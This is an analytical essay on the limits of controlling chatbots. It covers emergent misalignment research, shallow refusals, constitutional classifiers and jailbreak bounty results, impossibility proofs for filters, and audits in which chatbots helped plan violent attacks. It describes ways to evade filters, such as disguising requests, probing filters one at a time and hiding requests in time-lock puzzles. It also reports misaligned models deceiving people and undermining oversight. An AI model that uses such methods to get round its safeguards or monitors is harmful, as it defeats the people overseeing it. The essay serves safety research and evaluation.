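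*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two important controls from the original experiment. GPT-4o did not turn malicious after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. This suggested that flawed code alone was not enough, and that the model had learned from the hidden harm to the user. Later work has weakened the evidence from the second control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which educational examples did significantly raise the rate of misalignment.

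Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the main effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on separate sets of wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set produced broad misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the model for wrong answers without giving it examples to copy. The effect was milder in a more realistic test, where they trained a model in a way that rewarded cheating on real coding tasks. The model deceived people and undermined oversight more often, but it did not become broadly malicious.

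Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the code experiment on four models, including two large Chinese models from the Qwen family. They asked the models the eight selected questions and had GPT-4o score how well aligned the answers were, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
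| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores, so the security flaws explain only part of their decline. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge, so the fine-tuning is unlikely to have simply broken them.

Not every model shows the effect, however. Schreiber and Goldstein found it again in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open-weight models they tested, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. The malicious behaviour also appeared late, after a model had learned most of its coding task. In five of the seven runs in which it appeared, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping earlier and still kept at least 90% of the new skill. Stopping early is a useful precaution, but a developer has to be testing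 for the side effect to know when to stop, and OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy in April 2025.

### Repairs that hide the fault

Wang and colleagues also found that further training on about 200 examples of harmless answers stopped the model trained on insecure code from giving malicious answers on their test.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested such repairs by training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the set, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the same questions were put in a form that resembled the training material, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Training on harmless conversations afterwards had a similar outcome, and some misbehaviour remained on questions in that form even after 10,000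 examples.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training examples that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. Anthropic has used the method in training its commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way passed the standard tests, but that statements similar in form to the added one could still prompt malicious answers, even if they meant the opposite. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

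All three remedies reduced misbehaviour overall, so a developer is better off using them, but it may stop looking for problems once the test results are clean. The researchers had deliberately damaged these models and knew which contexts to test. A developer that has accidentally included some bad examples among millions of good ones does not know which contexts to test, and may have no reason to try the one in which the model misbehaves.

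Understanding the cause better would help a developer choose what to test. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal calculations that they call a "toxic persona", because it is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the normal model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the damaged models made such answers rarer. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the model's internal calculations before any fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 test questions were to the fine-tuning examples. The closer a question was to those examples, the more malicious the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They also took the supposed direction of misalignment from a model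 trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model worse.

If Li and colleagues are right, a developer could estimate in advance which questions a chatbot might handle badly after training on a batch of data, but it would first have to suspect that batch. Their method also only ranks the questions, and a developer that had promised a specific failure rate would need to know how often the chatbot fails on each one.

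### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues identified a related weakness in trained refusals in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma before and after safety training. On harmful requests, the two versions of each model differed strongly in the first few tokens (the fragments of text a model writes) of the answer and much less after that.

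A model chooses each token based on those before it, and in ordinary text the words "I cannot" are rarely followed by detailed instructions. Qi and colleagues showed this with a Llama model that had no safety training. When they gave it the first few words of a refusal and let it continue, its rate of harmful answers fell from about two thirds to about one in twenty. Training can therefore succeed easily by making the opening of a refusal very likely, which leaves little pressure to change what the model would write later in the answer.

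Such a model is safe as long as it starts by refusing. If an answer begins without a refusal, the model continues much as it would have before safety training. This finding helps explain why further training on a few harmful examples can undo safety training, since it only has to change those first few tokens.

Qi and colleagues also tried to repair the weakness by adding training examples in which an answer begins badly and then turns into a refusal, so that the models learned to stop partway through. When they tested answers that had already started badly, the share that stayed harmful fell from about half to less than one in twenty. The weakness therefore came from a particular way of training, not from language models in general. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current products. Reasoning models have more opportunity to recognise a harmful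 request in their chain of thought, before the answer begins. But Dubiński and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where training had corrected the behaviour in the situations it covered but not in others.

### A proof about behaviour that training reduces

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a behaviour rare but does not remove it, some input will bring it back.

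They treat the model as a mixture of two simpler models. P₋ behaves badly and P₊ behaves well, and the whole model is

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where α is the weight of the bad part. Training can make α tiny. But a language model adapts to the text it has received, and text that P₋ would be more likely to produce than P₊ shifts the balance towards P₋. If each sentence of the input raises the logarithm of the odds by β on average, the odds in favour of the bad part after *n* sentences are about

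α/(1 − α) × e^(βn).

This grows exponentially with *n*, so a long enough input outweighs any α above zero.

If α is one in a million and β is 2, for example, an attacker in this model needs about ten sentences to give the bad part 99% of the weight. If further training cuts α a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker still needs only about thirteen. Wolf and colleagues also showed that protective instructions placed before the input only lengthen the text an attacker needs.

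The result assumes that the bad part exists, so that α is greater than zero, and that the two parts remain distinguishable sentence after sentence. A developer can influence the second condition. Training a model on many hostile messages followed by refusals makes the well-behaved part more likely to produce hostile text too, which lowers β. With β at 0.01 instead of 2, the attacker in the example would need more than 1,800 sentences, which may exceed what the product accepts. Real models are also not known to divide neatly into two such parts.

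The theorem also does not show how an attacker could find the input or how long the search would take. It covers only the model, so a classifier outside the model could still block the input or the answer. It applies equally to rudeness and to weapons advice, regardless of the harm involved.

Within those bounds, the theorem gives a reason to remove a capability rather than suppress it. That fits the advantage Bengio and colleagues report for filtering the text before pre-training. The experiments on conditional misalignment do not test the theorem directly, but their results are what we would expect from it. The behaviour almost vanished from standard tests but returned in a fifth or more of answers in the right context.

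### Growing and patching

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and advocacy organisation that wants an international halt to the race for more powerful AI, draws a much broader conclusion. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* argues that automated processes "grow" a modern AI system, whereas engineers design ordinary software. Because the result is so complex and poorly understood, engineers cannot fix the root of a problem and can only patch each fault by trial and error as it appears.

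Grok is MIRI's main example, and much of it supports MIRI's argument. xAI had written the July instructions itself and still had to run experiments to find out which lines caused the problem. MIRI also reports that Musk tried to solve Grok's problems through the system prompt and complained that they lay in the foundation model. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI officially blamed the prompt, not the underlying model. MIRI also attributes the "MechaHitler" posts to the instruction that NPR described, which xAI did not include among the responsible lines. The example shows that a short instruction can have unintended effects, but it is weaker evidence about the root cause of Grok's behaviour.

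The speed of the repairs counts against MIRI's description of developers as having very limited control. OpenAI withdrew a faulty model from hundreds of millions of users in about a day once it had decided to, and xAI stopped Grok's replies on the day the posts appeared. Repairs this fast may be good enough for a flattering or offensive chatbot. But both companies acted after the public had received the answers, and both could go back to something that had worked before. Going back to an earlier version does not reverse the effects of a dangerous answer, and a fault that only appears in rare contexts may have been present in that version too.

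Developers can sometimes change how a behaviour arises, so MIRI's claim that they can only patch is also too strong. Schreiber and Goldstein could often prevent emergent misalignment by changing when training stopped, and Qi and colleagues repaired a weakness by changing the model's training examples. These methods are partial, though, and as the dispute over personas shows, researchers who can inspect a model's internal calculations still disagree about why its behaviour turned malicious.

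Newer models offer some evidence of progress. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark from November, measures how far harmful fine-tuning changes the behaviour of eight open-weight models. The two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Across the eight, however, newer models did not consistently change less, and in Costa and Vicente's experiment GPT-4.1 did much worse than the older GPT-4o. The two best models in the benchmark are also far smaller than the ones in which Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently, so the result may not hold for the largest systems. Gemma also became much more deceptive, with an increase more than five times its average change across all the behaviours tested.

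## What filters and monitoring add

Training can leave gaps that the developer doesn't know about, so companies also check messages and answers with classifiers and search their logs for signs of misuse. A classifier only has to recognise a harmful exchange, not correct the model, and the developer can retrain the classifier without changing how the model behaves.

### From a written list to a threshold

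*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts with a written list, called a constitution, of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up the production of restricted chemicals, but allows questions about common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. The allowed categories help the classifier learn where the boundary lies, so that it does not block chemistry in general.

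The researchers then turn the list into training examples. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rephrases these examples and adds known jailbreaks to some of them, so that the same content appears in many forms. Outside contractors supply harmless conversations. The researchers fine-tune two language models on all of this, one to judge the user's message and one to judge the answer. The second model gives a new score after each token of the answer, and the chatbot stops writing if the score passes a threshold.

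The developer chooses that threshold. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier scores each from 0 to 1. With invented but plausible figures, the results might be:

| Block scores above | Harmful messages blocked | Harmful messages missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 970 | 30 | 10,000 |
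| 0.3 | 995 | 5 | 100,000 |

Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 200 more harmful messages and blocks 900 more legitimate ones. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 stops only 25 more harmful messages and blocks another 90,000 legitimate ones, which is 3,600 for each harmful message. A developer might accept that trade-off to block requests about biological weapons, but probably not to block insults. The developer needs a better classifier to reduce both kinds of error at once.

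For the version it meant to be practical, Anthropic first capped wrongful refusals at between 0.5% and 5%, depending on the set of test conversations. It then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

### Two systems tested in 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, the first of which human attackers tried to break. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and estimates that 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

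The researchers estimate that the testers spent about 4,700 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. None of the testers' 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

This system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product. One report at first seemed to answer every question, but only because a software error let the chatbot send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic did not count this as a failure of the classifier, although a real user would still have received the text.

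The second system was practical to run, but it covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it only with automated attacks. They collected thousands of jailbreak attempts of kinds they had kept out of the classifiers' training, and used those that worked on a model without safety training. These attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with only its usual safety training, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase for questions about chemistry. They also required 23.7% more computing power. The evidence in 2025 that classifiers could withstand human attackers therefore came from a different system than the evidence that they were practical to run.

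Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success helps an attacker little, because making a weapon takes many steps. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. An attacker who needs detailed answers for all ten steps of a process would have a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting them. An attacker with some training who needs help with only two steps would have a 36% chance. Some steps are also probably better protected than others, since only four reports answered the hardest question in the test, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

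### The 2026 successor

Anthropic later found that attackers could disguise a question or an answer so that a classifier that saw only one of the two would miss the harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another. The researchers were not much reassured, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

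They replaced the separate classifiers with one that judges the answer together with the question. This took more computation, so they added a lighter first check that sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe that reads the main model's internal calculations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores. The probe can use a low threshold because the exchanges it flags get a second check instead of an immediate refusal.

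In a new reward programme, testers had to get answers to eight questions about weapons. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Computing use is shown relative to the 2025 design.

| System | Computing cost | Testers' attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
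| 2025 design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell by a large amount, but the gain in security is less certain. If the final version were as easy to break as the 2025 design, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through the programme. Refusals also fell less than they appear to have. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 2025 design's rate was only 0.073% in their own retest.

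Testers found four universal jailbreaks that got the 2025 design to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. They found none for the final version in about 1,736 hours, and none for the two-stage version without a probe. Expert attackers outside the reward programme then found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. So when a paid programme finds none, that is weak evidence about what determined experts could do.

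### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards from outside the companies. The first edition of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 leading AI systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. It used them to get forbidden information almost as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would have given.

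The time needed to jailbreak a system had grown, at least for the best-defended requests. The institute compares two systems released six months apart, both attacked with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. However, this roughly fortyfold increase comes from only two systems, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems.

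Protection also varies within a single product. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. Companies have concentrated on a few grave dangers, which is sensible if some failures are worse than others, but strong protection against biological misuse is little evidence that the rest of the product is well protected. The institute also found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work each company put into its defences.

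The institute later took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had specified, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before that model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the ones it was told about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

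These times do not exceed the seven hours recorded for biology in 2025, so the increase may not have continued or spread to other subjects. Hours of expert work may also become a poorer measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Claude Fable 5 has the best claim to have withstood testing, since Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it before its launch, although Amazon's researchers soon found a narrower bypass. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI also ran 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, on each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448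 for xAI's Grok 4.5. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok, while searches costing more than $14,200 each for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found none.

FAR.AI calls its test a floor, so passing it does not show that a model can resist every attack. A model from the GPT-5.6 family resisted every documented attack in the test, though experts from the UK institute had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in each round of testing before launch. FAR.AI also points out that an attacker refused by one product can try another. Strong safeguards on the most capable systems can still delay misuse until competitors catch up, and the UK institute argues that governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

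### A limit on what filters can detect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters cannot protect every possible model, though better engineering might make jailbreaks very difficult. Their main theorem concerns filters that check incoming messages and run much faster than the model they protect. Developers want such filters because a filter as large as the model would cost about as much to run.

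The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that takes a fixed amount of work to solve. The puzzle's maker chooses two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product, *n*. To solve the puzzle, someone must start with a number *r* and square it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. The result is

r^(2^t) mod n.

As far as cryptographers know, nobody can speed up the repeated squaring without knowing the two primes, even with many computers in parallel. The maker, who knows them, can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). In a toy puzzle with *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the remainder of 1,024 after division by 40 is 24. The maker computes 2²⁴ mod 55, which is 16, the same result as ten squarings. With very large primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut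 saves nearly all the work, though it saves little in this example.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle, which makes it look like a string of random digits. A program that writes text needs random digits to choose between likely words. The attacker gives it the encrypted request instead, and the program produces an ordinary-looking message. The target model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the message from a harmless one, so it could reliably block the message only by blocking harmless ones too.

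Another of their theorems covers filters that check answers, including filters more powerful than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise from the text. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

A developer therefore cannot claim that a low-compute filter will block every harmful request no matter which model it protects. The result matters most for a company that uses another firm's model and cannot inspect it.

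The proof does not show that attackers can use this method on today's chatbots. The model in the proof has to decode the hidden message and solve the puzzle, and Ball and colleagues concede that such behaviour may be contrived. The theorem also does not estimate how often real filters fail. If the decoded request leads to an obviously dangerous answer, an output filter may still catch it. The results concern filters outside the model, whereas Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal calculations and might detect a request after the model has decoded it.

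Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses which looked artificial have led to real attacks before. They cite the theft of more than $60 million in 2016 through a flaw that experts had considered theoretical, in programs running on the Ethereum blockchain. The UK institute warns of a more ordinary risk from the same difference in ability. A more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that its weaker monitor does not. In the system that human testers attacked in 2025, Anthropic built the classifiers from the same model they guarded. Its 2026 system uses a smaller model for the second check, which saves money but widens the difference in ability, although the probe may partly make up for this.

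### Looking across conversations

A filter must block or allow an exchange within moments, while an employee or another program can review weeks of stored conversations and detect a harmful task that someone has split into parts.

Weak signals also become useful when there are enough of them. Suppose a developer sets a sensitive alarm that blocks nothing but goes off for 1% of an ordinary user's messages and 20% of a careful attacker's. One alarm is weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary users vastly outnumber attackers. But if the alarms are independent, the attacker has a 98% chance of setting off at least five in 50 messages, compared with about 1 in 7,000 for the ordinary user.

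Even that error rate would be too high for automatic suspensions, because 1 in 7,000 of 700 million users is 100,000 people. The mistakes would also fall on particular groups. A network administrator who asks about software flaws every week might be flagged as often as an intruder, so someone has to consider the context before closing her account.

Testers in Anthropic's 2025 programme could keep trying after the classifiers blocked them, and they learned which of their answers had met the standard. Members of the public risk losing their accounts, so published testing hours may understate the effort needed to jailbreak the real product. However, an attacker can open new accounts, and one who uses somebody else's jailbreak leaves little evidence.

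The logs also supply new jailbreaks for retraining the classifiers. The UK institute attributes recent progress partly to faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks.

### Whether layers fail independently

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends combining several independent and overlapping layers of defence, so that if one fails, others still work. It compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections substantially even though each is imperfect. But it says these layers are unlikely to be enough on their own, partly because they focus on preventing accidents and malfunctions.

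A second layer helps only if it catches attacks that the first misses. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks.

Anthropic's results fall between these cases. When Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of their testers' attempts, about 14% succeeded against the safety-trained model alone. A classifier on the user's message cut this to 2%, and adding one on the answer stopped about three quarters of the remaining attacks, leaving 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less closely with an ordinary classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier caught more jailbreaks, so a developer gains more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another of the same kind.

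The layers still share some weaknesses. Anthropic trains the probe and the classifiers on examples from the same written list, so if the list omits a danger, all of them may miss it. In 2025 a single software error let text through after the classifier had worked correctly. The UK institute's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 got past all of that product's safeguards at once, according to The Decoder.

An attacker can also make independent layers less useful by defeating them one at a time. Suppose each of two filters lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker who has to get past both by luck in the same attempt needs 10,000 tries on average. If the chatbot's responses show which filter blocked the message, the attacker can look for a trick that gets past each filter separately. This takes about 100 tries per filter, or 200 in all, if the two tricks can be combined. A developer can make this harder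 by not revealing which filter blocked the message.

Account monitoring is more likely to fail separately, because it depends on a person's behaviour over time and not only on the wording of one exchange. Removing dangerous material before pre-training, which Bengio and colleagues found comparatively durable, also works differently from a classifier. In October 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported that such filtering was effective in open-weight protein models but might not survive fine-tuning.

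## Whether developers cannot control their chatbots or choose not to

In 2026, two organisations published tests in which leading chatbots helped plan violent attacks, but the organisations drew different conclusions. Kevin Walsh, a director at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, said the products are "not fully in the control" of the companies that run them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Imran Ahmed, head of the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), said the technology to prevent harm exists but companies lack the will to put safety before speed and profit, according to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. Developers need better methods if Walsh is right, whereas a law could make them use the methods they already have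 if Ahmed is right.

### Three explanations for a failure

Suppose a chatbot gives an intruder a working attack on an administrator's mail server. The developer may have been unable to prevent this because nobody knows how to do so without making the product useless. Or a method may exist that the developer did not use, because it cost too much, annoyed customers or delayed the launch, or because nobody at the company had tested for the problem. Or the developer may have decided that the chatbot should answer such requests. The developer had a choice in the last two cases, though it might regret the omission in the second but defend its decision in the third.

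Several kinds of evidence help distinguish inability from choice. If a similarly useful rival chatbot refuses the same request, a way to prevent the answer exists. If every chatbot answers, inability is more likely, although the companies may all have chosen to allow it. The developer's written rules show whether it meant to permit the answer. If the company makes a lasting fix within days, that suggests it could have done so earlier, but a patch that blocks only the reported wording shows very little.

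Internal records are the best evidence, because they show what a company knew and decided. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) describes a case in which some of this information became public. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations months earlier. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders judged that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised and the company lowered the threshold. Nobody knows whether a report to the police would have prevented the shooting, but the monitoring had worked and the company chose not to report the account.

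Outsiders rarely see such records, so they have to infer the explanation from how different products behave in tests.

### Plain questions from supposed teenagers

CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 and published the results in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The testers posed as two 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues.

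The testers asked four questions in each scenario, according to *Investigație CNN*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. They began with questions that suggested a troubled state of mind, then asked about past acts of violence, and finally asked for specific information about targets and weapons. They ran each combination twice, which gave 720 answers, or 72 for each chatbot.

About 75% of the answers gave usable help, and only 12% discouraged violence. Perplexity helped in 100% of its answers and Meta AI in 97%. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its answers and refused 49 out of 72 times, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. The security association ASIS International notes that My AI was the only other product to refuse more than half the time.

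The testers asked plainly, left the warning signs in view, and did not need a jailbreak. In one refusal, Claude said that the pattern across the user's questions raised concerns about his intentions. Walsh said in his GAO interview that current technology cannot work out the motive behind a question. Claude's refusal shows that a chatbot can sometimes do this when the user reveals the motive, but that doesn't help against a user who hides it.

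My AI's result also suggests that developers choose not to control their chatbots. Gizmodo calls My AI "just a ChatGPT wrapper", meaning that Snapchat built it on OpenAI's technology. Yet My AI, unlike ChatGPT, refused more than half the time. If both products used the same model, the difference came from instructions or filters that OpenAI could have added too. But they may have used different versions, which would make the comparison weaker evidence.

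The Center for Countering Digital Hate's petition *AI companies must stop putting people at risk* claims that the necessary safeguards "already exist" and that too many companies are choosing speed and profit instead. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), the notes of a briefing for European child-safety workers, gives the group's reasoning that guardrails are technically possible because Claude refused most of the questions.

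That argument holds for the failures that Claude avoided. But Claude did not refuse the other 23 requests, nearly a third of the total, so its record doesn't show that anyone knew how to make a chatbot refuse them all. Every tester gave signs of violent intent, so the test also doesn't show whether Claude's caution hinders users with harmless purposes, such as a hunter who asks about rifles or a parent who looks for a map of a school.

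Gizmodo also found the study limited in scope and statistical rigour. With 72 answers per product, chance alone could shift a result by about ten percentage points either way. That could account for differences between products with similar scores, but not for the gap between Claude, which failed to refuse 32% of the time, and Meta AI, which helped 97% of the time. The accounts may also have differed. Claude's app only admits adults, as Steel and colleagues point out, so a tester could not have openly registered as a 13-year-old. If Claude treated the tester as an adult, it had less reason to be cautious than its rivals did, so this difference is unlikely to explain why it refused more often.

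After the results came out, Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, while Google and OpenAI said they had newer models in place. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers. But newer models are not always safer. In a separate CCDH study that also used accounts posing as 13-year-olds, an older version of ChatGPT gave harmful content in 43% of its responses. GPT-5, which OpenAI had described as safer, did so in 53% of its responses to the same questions, according to Better Internet for Kids.

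### The same attacks on apps and programming interfaces

Steel and colleagues at McGill University ran a harder test in their Canadian audit. In May and June 2026, they attacked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through the consumer app and the programming interface, and Meta AI through its app only. They tried to obtain six kinds of content covered by a Canadian online safety bill: help with making fake intimate images of real people, bullying of children, encouragement of self-harm in children, hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorism.

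A language model played a determined user, with up to 20 messages per conversation, in English or French. A second model, from a company outside the audit, scored the answers. An attack counted as successful only if an answer was both convincing and specific. The researchers analysed 60 conversations for each app and each interface, 420 in all, and 145 attacks succeeded.

| Product | Attacks that succeeded through the programming interface | Attacks that succeeded in the consumer app |
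|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | Not tested | 5% |

Steel and colleagues conclude that the gap between products is "a fixable design choice, not a technical limit". The best support for this is that two companies achieved low rates in different ways. Anthropic relied on the model's own training, and its filters did not block any of the 60 conversations in the Claude app. Meta relied on a classifier, which blocked 87% of conversations. Google could have tried either approach. It has published a safety classifier, ShieldGemma, for other developers, but it does not disclose whether Gemini uses it, and the auditors observed no blocks in Gemini's app. Google seems not to have used a method it had available, although the audit did not test whether ShieldGemma would have stopped these attacks.

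The auditors did not score over-refusal, so their success rates leave out a drawback of strict controls. Meta AI's classifier often stopped a conversation at a harmless opening message and then locked the account for 24 hours. Its 5% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The audit offers no comparable evidence about Claude, so it is unclear whether Claude refuses many legitimate users.

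Steel and colleagues also argue that "the binding constraint is cost, not capability", and cite Anthropic's 2025 reward programme. But the system that withstood the programme's testers refused far too many ordinary requests to be a commercial product. The programme is also an odd explanation for Claude's result here, since the classifiers had no visible effect on it.

Their argument about incentives is more convincing. A chatbot that refuses too often loses customers to one that refuses less, so competition corrects excessive caution. But a company rarely loses a customer when its chatbot's answer harms someone, and often nobody else finds out about the harm. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to leave a chatbot too permissive even when they know how to make it stricter.

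A company that didn't know its chatbot failed to resist most of these attacks could have found out cheaply. The audit cost about $42 in fees for outside models, plus the use of one specialised chip at a university.

The audit gives less evidence about what a consumer app adds to a model. ChatGPT's app resisted more attacks than its programming interface, but the researchers tested GPT-5.3-chat through the interface, while the free app mostly supplied the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the larger GPT-5.5. The app's safeguards, the change of model or both could explain the difference. Gemini's app also switched between two models. The researchers reached the programming interfaces through an intermediary, OpenRouter, which may also have affected the results. Only Claude used the same model in the app and the programming interface, and its two results differ by just three conversations.

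Some of the results are hard to explain as developers' choices. Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, so the researchers repeated the interface tests on it. The overall success rate barely changed, from 58% to 62%, but the rates for individual subjects changed much more, some rising and others falling. Attacks seeking self-harm content succeeded in 10 of 12 conversations with the old model and 4 of 12 with the new one. Attacks seeking content on the bullying of children succeeded in 1 of 6 conversations with the old model and all 6 with the new one. The new model was also easier to attack in English than the old one, but harder to attack in French.

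Google had no obvious reason to want its chatbot to become stricter about self-harm and more willing to help users bully children. Both changes look like side effects of training that Google either did not foresee or did not check for. The samples are small, but the change on bullying is too large to attribute confidently to chance.

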